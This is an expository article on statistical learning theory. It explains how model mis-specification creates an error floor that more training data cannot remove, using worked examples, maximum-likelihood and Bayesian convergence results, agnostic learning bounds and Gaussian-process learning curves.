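# How mis-specification of the model class limits the gains from more training data

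## Model classes and the three parts of prediction error

A prediction model is a rule that takes measured inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and estimates an outcome, such as the chance of a stroke. A learning method fits this rule to examples whose outcomes are already known. Most people who plan such work expect more examples to give better predictions, and they are often right. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, call this a central assumption in choosing a sample size. They add that it depends on the model being able to represent the true relationship between inputs and outcome. If the model cannot, its performance may never reach the best possible level, however many patients join the study.

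This happens because a learning method chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules. More examples help it choose a better rule but don't expand the set. Once the method has roughly found the best candidate, more data help little, and the error levels off above the lowest level the inputs allow. In some constructed problems, more data even make predictions worse. Whether to collect more data or change the model therefore depends on how the error divides into parts, which requires a few definitions.

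### Definitions

The *model class* is the set of all functions or distributions that a learning method can return. Examples include the set of all straight lines and the set of all functions that a neural network of a given size can compute. A class is *well-specified* for a particular problem if it contains the true relationship between inputs and outcome, and *mis-specified* if it does not.

Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, thinks people should rarely believe a model is well-specified. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, say that mis-specification always exists, since models simplify. If so, how far the class falls short matters more for real data than whether it does. Simulations can vary this deliberately. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) generates data from a linear rule, a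 quadratic rule, and a quadratic rule with an added cubic term, and treats the three as no, mild and severe mis-specification.

A *loss* is a number for how bad a single prediction is. The squared loss, (y − ŷ)² for an outcome y and a prediction ŷ, is the usual choice when the outcome is a quantity. The *expected error* of a rule is its average loss over new cases from the same population. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the *learning curve* as the expected error of the fitted model plotted against the number of training examples n, averaged over all the training sets of that size that one might have drawn. The averaging matters because a single training set can be lucky or unlucky. (Papers on neural networks often use "learning curve" for something else, the error plotted against the number of optimisation steps on one fixed dataset.)

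Last, the *best-in-class model* is the member of the class with the lowest expected error. It depends on the loss and on how often each input occurs, so the same class can have different best models for different uses.

### The split

Write R(f) for the expected error of a rule f. Let f\* be the best rule of any kind given the measured inputs, f_C the best-in-class model, and f_n the model fitted to n examples. Then

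R(f_n) = R(f\*) + [R(f_C) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_C)].

R(f\*) is the *noise floor*, the error that would remain even if we knew the true relationship. The *approximation error* is the difference between the best-in-class model's error and the noise floor. The *estimation error* is the difference between the fitted model's error and the best-in-class model's error.

This decomposition holds for any loss because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities, as Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. It is useful because its terms depend on different things. The approximation error does not depend on the training set, so more data cannot change it while the model class stays fixed. More data does reduce the estimation error, under conditions given by the convergence theorems. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet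 (2007) add a further term, *optimisation error*, for cases where the computer stops before finding the best fit to the training data.

The usual effects of the available remedies are these:

| Remedy | Noise floor | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training examples | no change | no change | falls |
| A richer class that contains the old one | no change | falls or stays the same | usually rises |
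| More or better-measured inputs | falls or stays the same | can go either way | usually rises |

The entry is "can go either way" because a new input that carries information lowers the noise floor but also changes the target that the class has to approximate. If the class makes poor use of the new input, some of what used to count as noise now counts as approximation error. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) contains a similar table, with approximation and estimation error merged into one "learning error". In that table, the choice of inputs affects both irreducible and learning error, while the number of training cases affects only learning error.

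Hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age nine, with 2,121 children to train on. The best entry scored an R² of 0.19 on children held back for testing, where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. Among other things, they learned that one girl's father had died after the last survey used as input, and that one boy had spent the relevant term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. Training on more children would not have added either fact to the inputs. The interviews do not show how much of the error comes from missing inputs like these, and the R² of 0.19 alone is compatible with any mixture of the three parts of prediction error.

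The noise floor is often called "irreducible", but it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, stress that an outcome that is hard to predict from a current survey may be easy to predict from records that become available later. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, note that the roll of a die, the standard example, is pure chance if one measures nothing but deterministic if one could measure the die's starting position and every rotation.

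Brown and Ali show that approximation and estimation error differ from *bias* and *variance*, although many texts treat the two pairs as synonyms. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. In a synthetic problem, they fitted regression trees of increasing depth, which predict from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Beyond a depth of six, the bias was essentially zero, but even the best tree of that depth had positive approximation error. This can happen because the average of many trees need not be a tree in the class, and can fit better than any member. Zero bias therefore does not prove that the class contains the truth.

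### A straight line through a parabola

Each part of the prediction error can be calculated by hand in a small example. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let y = x² plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.01. The loss is squared error, so the noise floor is 0.01. The model class is all straight lines a + bx, fitted by least squares.

The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is the average of x³, which is zero by symmetry. So the best line is flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3. Its approximation error is the variance of x²:

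1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089.

The best straight line thus has a test error of about 0.099, nine tenths of it due to the shape of the class.

Let r = y − 1/3 be the residual from the best line. When n is large, the estimation error of least squares is roughly (1/n) times the average of r²(1 + 3x²), where the 1 comes from estimating the intercept and the 3x² from estimating the slope. These two terms contribute 0.099 and 0.150, so the line's test error is about 0.099 + 0.249/n. If the true function were a straight line, r would be pure noise and the numerator would be only 0.02. Mis-specification therefore raises the error floor and also slows the approach to it, because the curvature that a line cannot represent acts as extra noise in the fit.

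Now let the class be all quadratics, a + bx + cx². This class contains the true function, so the approximation error is zero. Each of the three coefficients adds about 0.01/n to the test error, for a total of about 0.010 + 0.030/n.

| Training examples | Line: test error | of which estimation error | Quadratic: test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1113 | 0.0124 | 0.0115 |
| 100 | 0.1014 | 0.0025 | 0.0103 |
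| 1,000 | 0.0991 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |
| infinity | 0.0989 | 0 | 0.0100 |

These figures are large-sample approximations, and the row for 20 examples is the least accurate. Going from 20 examples to 1,000 lowers the line's error by about 11 per cent, while adding a squared term and keeping the same 20 examples lowers it by about 90 per cent.

How badly a class is mis-specified depends partly on where the inputs fall. If x ranges over [0, 1] instead, the best line is x − 1/6, and its approximation error is 1/180, or about 0.006, one sixteenth of what it was. The true function and the model class are the same as before, but the parabola is much closer to straight over this interval.

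With the original range but a noise variance of 4 instead of 0.01, the same formulas give the line a lower test error than the quadratic until the training set passes about 42 examples, because estimating the extra coefficient from such noisy data adds more error than the 0.089 it removes. Beyond that size, the quadratic, which is the correct class, always has the lower error. A misspecified class can therefore be the better choice when the training set is small and noisy.

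The same trade-off arises in forecasting how long a machine has before it fails, which Le and Nguyen (2026) study in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction from complete degradation trajectories*. Each training example is a complete run to failure, which is expensive, so engineers save data by assuming a formula for how wear progresses. The paper's bound on the error is a fixed penalty for assuming the wrong formula, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. For lithium batteries with a mean life of 806 charging cycles, they calculate that assuming straight-line wear leaves an error of about 270 cycles that no further batteries would remove. An exponential formula, also wrong but closer, leaves about 36. They add that with fewer than about 20 runs, a simple wrong formula can still beat a correct complex one. The two battery figures come from comparing assumed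 wear formulas, not from training on more and more batteries, so they show only how large the penalty could be.

### Ways of being mis-specified

The line in the example has the *wrong functional form* because it uses the right input but cannot curve. A *missing interaction* is harder to spot, because the model can seem to handle each input well on its own. Let y = x₁x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let the class contain all sums of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, with no limit on how flexible each function is. The average of y over x₂ is zero at every value of x₁, and the average over x₁ is zero at every value of x₂. The best member of the class is therefore the constant zero, and its approximation error is 1/9, the entire variance of y.

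A *wrong noise assumption* can arise in models that return a whole distribution instead of a single number. Kato and colleagues take a regression in which the true noise has heavy tails, so that extreme values are fairly common, while the model assumes bell-shaped Gaussian noise. Even with infinite data, the fitted distribution will not match the true one. Whether this matters depends on the use, because the forecast of the average outcome may be good while the predicted probability of an extreme outcome is badly wrong. In other cases, the average itself is the wrong target. Kato and colleagues describe a fork in the road, where the right output is "left or right" but a model restricted to a single Gaussian steers between the two.

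The definitions fit the fourth kind, a *missing input*, less neatly. Gruber and colleagues state that, for recorded inputs x and an unrecorded variable z, the variance of the outcome given x alone equals the average variance that would remain if z were also known, plus the average squared shift in the mean that z produces. Leaving z out adds the second term to the noise floor.

If the parabola is changed to y = x² + 0.3z plus the same noise, where z is an unrecorded variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise floor given x alone becomes 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A quadratic in x is still the best possible predictor of the average outcome, and its learning curve is about 0.100 + 0.300/n. On a chart, this would be hard to tell apart from the straight line's curve in the original problem, 0.099 + 0.249/n. Adding a squared term would lower the straight line's error floor, but lowering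 the quadratic's would require recording z.

Whether the quadratic class is mis-specified here depends on how the truth is defined. If the truth is the average of y at each x, the class is correctly specified and the extra 0.09 is noise. If the truth also depends on z, no function of x alone can equal it, so the class is mis-specified and the same 0.09 is approximation error. The total error is the same under both definitions. Defining the noise floor relative to the measured inputs seems more useful, because approximation error then includes only what a richer class could remove.

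Much of one disagreement in the literature comes from this choice. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators, which are model classes that can come arbitrarily close to any reasonable function and include many kinds of deep neural network. They think attention should go to the systematic error caused by finite data and by the penalties that training places on complicated fits. Gruber and colleagues reject the idea that flexible learners make model error safe to ignore, because it assumes that all the relevant inputs are available and measured without error. Both can be right, since Jiménez and colleagues define the truth by the available inputs and Gruber and colleagues define it by the inputs that matter. Kato and colleagues raise a separate doubt that applies under any definition. A suitable network exists under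 the approximation theorem, but it may need an impractical number of units, and training may not find it.

Jiménez and colleagues also note that many models estimate their noise level from their own errors, and that systematic misfit inflates this estimate. For the straight line above, fitted with a Gaussian noise term to unlimited data, the estimated noise variance would be 0.099, when the true value is 0.01. Anyone who took this estimate as the noise floor would wrongly conclude that prediction error could not be reduced further.

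### Plateaus and floors

A *plateau* is a flat stretch of a learning curve, which may or may not end. A *floor* is the value the curve approaches as the amount of data grows without limit. If the method converges to the best model in its class, its floor is the noise floor plus the approximation error. That sum is 0.099 for the line and 0.010 for the quadratic.

A plateau in a learning curve can be temporary. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, recounts how Bryan and Harter measured people learning telegraphic code in 1899. They found stretches with no visible progress while learners were moving from single letters to words and from words to phrases, after which progress resumed. These curves track human practice rather than training set size, but Novikov notes a formal analogue in some exactly solved models of machine learning. He also warns that a plateau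 can be an artefact of averaging different curves across learners or skills.

Researchers usually estimate a floor by fitting a formula that includes a constant. *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* (2026), a study of machine learning for chemistry, models the error at N training examples as ε∞ + A·N^(−β), where ε∞ is the floor and A and β describe how the error falls towards it. The study takes ε∞ to be zero when the outcomes are deterministic and exactly labelled, and positive when the labels are noisy or inconsistent. This is correct only if the model class contains the true function or can come arbitrarily close to it. In the parabola example, the straight line has a floor of 0.089 even when the data contain no noise.

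## General theorems: where a mis-specified model settles as data grow

In the parabola example, the least-squares fit approached the best straight line as the data grew. Similar results hold for most standard ways of fitting a model, and statisticians have worked out what the fit approaches and how fast.

### Maximum likelihood and the closest distribution

*Maximum likelihood* picks the parameter value θ that makes the observed data most probable. Let the data be n independent draws from a true distribution with density g, and let the model class be a family of densities f_θ that may or may not include g. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far f_θ lies from g:

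D(g‖f_θ) = E[log g(X) − log f_θ(X)],

where X is a new draw from g and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not quite a distance, because swapping g and f_θ usually changes its value.

The *log loss* of a forecast is −log f_θ(x), which is large when the forecast gave a low probability to what happened. The divergence D(g‖f_θ) is the average extra log loss from predicting with f_θ instead of the true distribution g. Under this loss, the noise floor is the average of −log g(X), and the approximation error is the smallest divergence from g of any model in the class.

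Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture from an introductory statistics course, shows in a few steps why maximum likelihood finds the member with the smallest divergence:

1. Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log f_θ(x) over the training data.
2. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches E[log f_θ(X)] as n grows.
3. That expectation equals E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ).
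4. The term E[log g(X)] does not involve θ, so the θ that maximises the whole expression is the θ that minimises the divergence.

The law of large numbers covers one θ at a time. A full proof needs the convergence to hold for all θ together and a single θ to have the smallest divergence. Peter Huber gave very general conditions for convergence in 1967. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits the result to Huber and Robert Berk, who worked independently, and combines it with standard errors and tests that remain valid when the model is wrong. Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, describes the change of aim as giving up on convergence to the truth and asking only for convergence to the best approximation.

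Suppose waiting times at a clinic are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, and an analyst fits an exponential distribution, which has a single parameter, its mean. The maximum likelihood estimate of that mean is the average recorded wait, so as data grow the fit approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. This distribution has the correct mean, but it gives a probability of e⁻², about 14 per cent, to waits of more than 20 minutes, which never happen. The divergence is 1 − log 2, or about 0.307, and recording more waits does not reduce it.

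"Closest" here means closest in log loss. The log loss goes to infinity as the forecast probability goes to zero, so the closest member can depend heavily on rare, extreme observations, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. For regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², the log loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the closest member is also the best by squared error. In other cases, the log loss may be a *surrogate loss*, which the analyst minimises in training in place of the measure that eventually matters. The theorem then guarantees only the best member by log loss, which may not be the best by that measure.

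### The speed of the approach

Let θ\* be the parameter of the closest member and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂. Expanding that slope around θ\*, the Stanford lecture finds that θ̂ − θ\* is approximately the average slope of log f_θ(x) at θ\*, divided by the average downward curvature there. The average slope scatters around zero with covariance K/n, where K is the covariance of the slope for a single observation. The curvature settles at its expected value V. The covariance of θ̂ is therefore about

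V⁻¹ K V⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the *sandwich covariance* because K sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model class contains the true distribution, K equals V and the formula reduces to the textbook V⁻¹/n. In a mis-specified class, K and V generally differ, so the textbook standard errors are wrong even with unlimited data.

The cost in prediction follows from the same two matrices. Near θ\*, the expected log loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature V, so a miss of θ̂ − θ\* costs half of (θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ\*). *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) gives the limiting distribution of this cost. Its average is the trace of V⁻¹K divided by 2n, which *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) writes as d_eff/(2n), calling d_eff the *effective dimension*. Altogether,

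expected log loss ≈ noise floor + D(g‖f_θ\*) + d_eff/(2n).

Only the last term, the estimation error, contains n, and it halves each time the data double.

d_eff equals the number of parameters when the class is correct, but it can be smaller or larger when the class is wrong. The exponential distribution fitted to the clinic's waits has one parameter but an effective dimension of 1/3, because waits spread evenly over 20 minutes vary less than exponential waits with the same mean. Its estimation error is about 0.17/n. After only ten recorded waits, that is roughly 0.017, or 5 per cent of the approximation error, so almost all further improvement must come from changing the class. If the waits had a mean of 10 minutes but a standard deviation of 20, because most patients are seen immediately and a few wait for hours, the effective dimension would be 4.

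### When the wrong class predicts better

In the noisy version of the parabola example, the wrong class predicted better up to a crossing point at about 42 examples. Such crossing points are easy to calculate for least squares. For example, we can compare straight lines with quadratics when y = x + 0.1x² plus noise of variance 0.25, with x uniform on [−1, 1].

The best line differs from the true function by 0.1(x² − 1/3), a tenth of the difference in the parabola example. Its approximation error is therefore a hundredth of the earlier 4/45, or about 0.00089, and the quadratic's is zero.

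For the estimation error, converting d/(2n) from log loss back to squared error gives σ²d/n. The quadratic's three coefficients cost 0.75/n. The line's two cost 0.50/n, plus about 0.002/n for the curvature it misses. The two classes predict equally well when

0.00089 + 0.502/n = 0.75/n,

which gives n ≈ 280. This is a large-sample approximation, but the terms it neglects would move the crossing by only a few examples.

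| Training examples | Line: error above the noise floor | Quadratic: error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00591 | 0.00750 |
| 280 | 0.00268 | 0.00268 |
| 1,000 | 0.00139 | 0.00075 |
| 10,000 | 0.00094 | 0.00008 |
| infinity | 0.00089 | 0 |

More generally, if k extra coefficients remove an approximation error Δ, they start to reduce total error at about n = kσ²/Δ. Halving the curvature in the example, from 0.1 to 0.05, would raise this threshold to about 1,100.

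At 280 examples, the standard error of the coefficient on x² is about 0.1, the same size as the coefficient. The usual test of statistical significance requires an estimate about twice its standard error, so anyone who waits for that will typically keep the line until there are around 1,100 examples, long after the quadratic has become the better predictor. The choice matters little here, though, because with a noise floor of 0.25, the two models' total errors at 100 examples differ by less than 1 per cent.

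### Why a posterior can concentrate on a wrong model

Bayesian methods don't pick a single θ. They start from a prior distribution over the class and update it to a *posterior distribution*, which gives each θ a probability in light of the data. If two members start out equally probable, the logarithm of the posterior odds between θ\* and another value θ is the sum of log f_θ\*(x) − log f_θ(x) over the observations. On average, this is

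n × [D(g‖f_θ) − D(g‖f_θ\*)].

The odds in favour of θ\* therefore grow exponentially with n. The formula contains only the difference between the two divergences, so if every member of the class fits badly, the shared part of the misfit cancels and the posterior concentrates just as it would in a good class. In the clinic, the exponential distribution with mean 10 is closer to the truth than the one with mean 12 by 0.0157 per observation. After 1,000 waits, the typical odds in favour of mean 10 are about six million to one, although both distributions give substantial probability to waits that cannot occur.

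Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and that it need not converge to any fixed distribution over that set. Suppose we model a fair coin with a class that contains only two coins, with chances of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.6 coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is common, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one in favor of one coin. With enough further tosses, the surplus will change sign, and the posterior will eventually put nearly all its probability on the other coin.

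The posterior behaves more regularly when the class is smooth and has a single closest member. For this case, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/n. This centre is correct for estimating θ\*, but the covariance should be the sandwich covariance. The theorem's conditions matter, because in some constructed problems the posterior does not approach the best member.

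One example is a class of normal distributions with unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1, when the true variance is σ². A 95 per cent posterior interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample mean, but the sample mean has a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time. This holds at every sample size, because the interval's width and the standard error both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If σ is below 1, the interval is too wide.

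Jewson reviews several repairs. A common one raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight against the prior and widens the posterior. A single power cannot generally match the sandwich covariance for every parameter, so other methods adjust the shape of the posterior directly. With the same log loss and a fixed power, the posterior still concentrates at the same θ\*, so raising the likelihood to a power improves the calibration of the intervals but does not lower the floor on prediction error. Jewson notes that the influence of a wrong model, unlike that of a poor prior, generally does not fade with more data.

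### The worst case under log loss

Maximum likelihood can have arbitrarily large estimation error if the truth is awkward enough, because the effective dimension depends on the unknown truth. A better method can avoid this. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study the best worst-case performance that any method can achieve. The model class is Θ, and the true distribution comes from a larger set Φ. A method's *regret* is its expected log loss on the next observation minus that of the best member of Θ. The method may predict with distributions outside Θ.

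They prove that the smallest achievable worst-case regret equals the maximum, over all ways π of spreading probability across the possible truths in Φ, of

I(Yₙ; Φ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁) − E_π[approximation error].

The *mutual information* I measures how much knowing the truth would still help someone predict observation n after seeing the previous n − 1. The subtraction lowers the weight of truths far from Θ, because even the best member of Θ predicts them badly and is therefore easy to match. The hardest truths lie inside Θ or close to it, and the regret depends mainly on the size of Θ. For a smooth class with d parameters, the regret is typically about d/(2n).

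For a class of coins whose chance of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75, with n = 1,000, the computed worst-case regret is 0.9798/(2n) when the true coin belongs to the class. It rises only to 0.9816/(2n) when the true coin can have any chance of heads from 0 to 1. These calculated cases are stronger evidence than the general upper bound, which includes a leftover term that tends to zero but might do so more slowly than 1/n.

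Some methods avoid the extra estimation error that mis-specification can cause. Suppose the model class is normal distributions with variance fixed at 1, but the true standard deviation σ is 3. Maximum likelihood then has an estimation error of 9/(2n). Predicting with the same sample mean of n observations but a variance of 1 + 1/n reduces the regret to ½ log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), which does not depend on σ. The wider forecast divides every squared error by 1 + 1/n, which exactly offsets the error in the estimated mean. Vituri and Feder credit Jaouad Mourtada with the proof that this is the optimal regret for all independent data with finite variance. The wider forecast is an average of the distributions in the class, weighted by the posterior under a flat prior, and is not itself in the class.

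Predictions can have low regret and still be poor. If the true coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the best coin in the class does so 75 per cent of the time, the best coin's approximation error is about 0.072. The worst-case regret at n = 1,000 is about 0.0005, roughly 150 times smaller.

### Agnostic learning

Classification has guarantees of the same kind that need no probability model of the data. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, describe the setting, which Kearns, Schapire and Sellie named *agnostic* learning in 1994. A method sees n independent examples with yes-or-no labels from an arbitrary distribution and tries to get its error rate close to that of the best rule in a class H. Whether this is possible at a speed that holds for all distributions depends on the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of points that rules in H can label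 in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is finite, the worst-case gap to the best rule falls as 1/√n, but if it is infinite, no method can bring that gap to zero.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the gap depends on the error rate L\* of the best rule. For a class of VC dimension d, they constructed a method whose error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

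L\* + C × [√(L\*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n].

A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. Their method can also return rules outside H, but these are still compared with the best rule in H.

The L\* at the front of the bound does not shrink as n grows. It is the noise floor plus the approximation error of H, and the bound depends only on their sum. An L\* of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, or that they follow an exact pattern H cannot express. The bound is the same in both cases, although a richer class would help only in the second. L\* also appears under the square root, so the gap to L\* falls as 1/n if H contains a perfect rule, but otherwise the worst-case gap eventually falls only as 1/√n.

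The theorem is not useful for choosing a sample size because its constant C is in the hundreds of millions. With L\* = 0.1 and d = 10, the bound stays above 1, the highest possible error rate, until there are more than 10¹⁶ examples.

The rate of 1/√n also looks slower than the 1/n of maximum likelihood, partly because a worst case over all distributions can use a different distribution for each n, while a real problem has only one. Hanneke and Moran worked out the best rates for a fixed distribution. If H is finite, the gap falls exponentially, because the best rule's error is lower than the next best's by a fixed margin and the chance of confusing the two soon becomes tiny. If H is infinite, the best rate is nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class.

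### Classes that grow with the data

If a fixed class leaves a permanent error, one remedy is to enlarge the class as data arrive. For example, one might add a higher power of x to a polynomial whenever the sample is large enough to support it. Statisticians call such a sequence of classes a *sieve*. Many nonparametric methods do something similar without specifying the classes explicitly. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases, and it can capture finer detail as more data provide closer matches.

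When the model class grows with the data, the best rate of growth balances approximation error against estimation error. *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (Ding, Diao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a class with d parameters has approximation error c₁γ⁻ᵈ, for some γ above 1, and estimation error c₂d/n. The sum of the two is smallest when d grows like log n. The total error then falls like (log n)/n, almost as fast as in a correct class of fixed size.

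This example is favourable, because each new parameter removes a fixed share of the remaining approximation error. Often the approximation error falls only as a power, d⁻ᵃ. The best d then grows like n^(1/(a+1)), and the total error falls like n^(−a/(a+1)). For functions with s derivatives and p inputs, a is usually 2s/p. With two derivatives and one input, the error falls as n^(−0.8), and halving it takes about 2.4 times as much data. With ten inputs, it falls as n^(−0.29), and halving it takes about 11 times as much.

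Ding and colleagues also simulated outcomes from a logistic regression with 100 inputs of decreasing importance and fitted models that used the first input, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. The error on new data fell and then rose as they added inputs, and the best number of inputs was higher with 200 examples than with 100.

In practice, nobody knows c₁ or a, so the analyst has to choose the class from the data. The Akaike criterion, a standard rule, adds a penalty of d/n to the average training loss. Takeuchi's criterion allows for mis-specification by using the effective dimension, which makes the penalty d_eff/n. Ding and colleagues prove that a generalised form of Takeuchi's criterion eventually predicts as well as the best candidate, even when all the candidates are wrong. The right rule depends on whether one believes that a candidate is correct. The Bayesian information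 criterion usually finds the correct class if it is among the candidates, but Ding and colleagues note that the criterion is suboptimal for prediction otherwise.

Enlarging the model class removes the approximation error only if the additions can represent what the class was missing. In the earlier example of a missing interaction, making the separate functions of x₁ and x₂ more flexible removes none of the error. Even infinite-dimensional classes can be mis-specified. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior in such cases concentrates near the members with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, much as it does in small classes.

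Some methods avoid this problem in the limit because they are *universally consistent*, meaning that their error approaches the noise floor whatever the distribution. But consistency guarantees very little about the error at any particular sample size n. Hanneke and Moran show that with the richest classes, for any method and any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the gap between the error and the noise floor exceeds that rate, up to constants, at infinitely many sample sizes. One such rate, 1/log(log n), is about 0.52 at a thousand examples and still 0.33 at a billion. Useful rates come from assumptions about the truth, such as smoothness, which can also be wrong.

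### What the theorems leave out

The theorems' most important omission is the size of the approximation error. They show that this error stays constant in a fixed class, but calculating it requires the true distribution, as it did for the clinic and the nearly straight curve. One therefore cannot tell from the theorems whether a given project has reached its equivalent of 280 examples.

Most of the formulas also describe large samples, and how large depends on the problem. For logistic regression, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* proves a guarantee that requires n to exceed a multiple of B(log B)⁴(d + Bt), where B is the strength of the signal and the permitted chance of failure shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. The guarantee therefore needs a larger sample when the signal is stronger.

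The 1/n approximation requires a unique closest member and well-behaved curvature around it. Ding and colleagues note that neural networks may have no unique closest parameter value. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The results above also mostly assume that the training examples are independent and come from the same population as the new cases. If the populations differ, more training data can bring the fit closer to the wrong target. Even in the standard setting, Shalizi still wants to better understand the meaning of the fitted parameters, and tests and confidence sets for them, according to *Misspecification in Statistical Models*.

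Nor does convergence to the best member rule out a temporary plateau, or even a rise in expected error, along the way.

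## Exactly solved learning curves: temporary plateaus and permanent floors

A convergence theorem gives the end point of a learning curve and sometimes the speed of the final approach. For a few models, theorists can calculate the expected error at every training set size. Some of these curves stay flat for a long stretch, or even rise, before falling to the noise floor.

### Gaussian process regression

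*Gaussian process regression* starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data. The analyst specifies this distribution through a *covariance function* C(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The behavior of C at nearby inputs determines how smooth the functions are. The covariance exp(−|x − x′|/l) gives typical functions so jagged that they have no slope anywhere, while the popular *radial basis function* covariance, exp(−|x − x′|²/2l²), gives infinitely differentiable ones. The *length scale* l is roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably. The analyst also chooses a noise variance σ². The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training outcomes.

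All of these choices are assumptions about the problem. Sollich (2001), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, calculated the error that results when they are wrong. A *teacher* process draws a function from a Gaussian process and adds noise to its values. A *student* model fits the resulting data with a different covariance function or noise variance. The error is the squared difference between the student's prediction and the teacher's noise-free function, so it excludes the noise floor and is zero for a perfect student. Sollich averaged this error over many teacher functions and training sets. If student and teacher match, more data cannot raise that average, as Loog and Viering (2022) explain in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*.

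### Why the curve has steps

The calculation splits the covariance function into *eigenfunctions*, a fixed set of basic patterns. A random function from the process is a sum of these patterns with independent random coefficients, and the *eigenvalue* λ of a pattern is the variance of its coefficient. The student learns a pattern once nλ is well above σ² plus the student's remaining uncertainty about the function. Until then, it estimates the pattern's coefficient as close to zero. Sollich assumed that the student and teacher have the same eigenfunctions and differ only in their eigenvalues.

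Suppose each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the covariance depends only on the distance between two lists. The eigenfunctions are then a constant, the d single values, the products of two values, the products of three, and so on. For large d, the eigenvalue shrinks by a factor of about d with each value added to the product. The student therefore needs around d examples to learn the single values, d²/2 to learn the pairs and d³/6 to learn the triples, and the error hardly changes between these stages.

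For a teacher with a radial basis function covariance, length scale √d and total variance 1, Sollich's large-d formulas give these steps:

| Patterns | Number when d = 100 | Share of the teacher's variance | Error once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| Single values | 100 | 0.368 | 0.264 |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 0.184 | 0.080 |
| Triples | 161,700 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The heights of the plateaus depend only on the teacher, so different students get stuck at the same levels.

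The plateau at 0.264 ends because the student's covariance gives the pairs a small positive eigenvalue. In a linear model class, which has only the constant and the single values, that eigenvalue is zero, so the error never falls below 0.264. With d = 100 and a noise variance of 0.001, Sollich's approximation gives similar errors after 500 examples, about 0.31 for a student that matches the teacher and 0.32 for a well-tuned linear fit. After 50,000 examples, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.26.

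### Overfitting peaks

While the student is learning the single values, the contribution of the pairs and triples acts as extra noise, with a variance of 0.264 in the example. If the student's covariance function implies a far lower variance for this noise, the student fits the noise as if it were signal. The damage is greatest when the number of examples is about equal to the number of coefficients at that stage, because the data then only just determine the coefficients, and small disturbances in the outcomes can shift them a long way.

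Suppose the student has the correct noise variance, 0.001, but a length scale four times the teacher's. Its covariance function then implies that only 0.002 of the variance lies beyond the single values. For large d, the formulas give an error of 0.63 before the student starts to learn the single values. More data then make the predictions worse for a while, with the error rising to about 0.78 at n = d before it falls towards 0.26.

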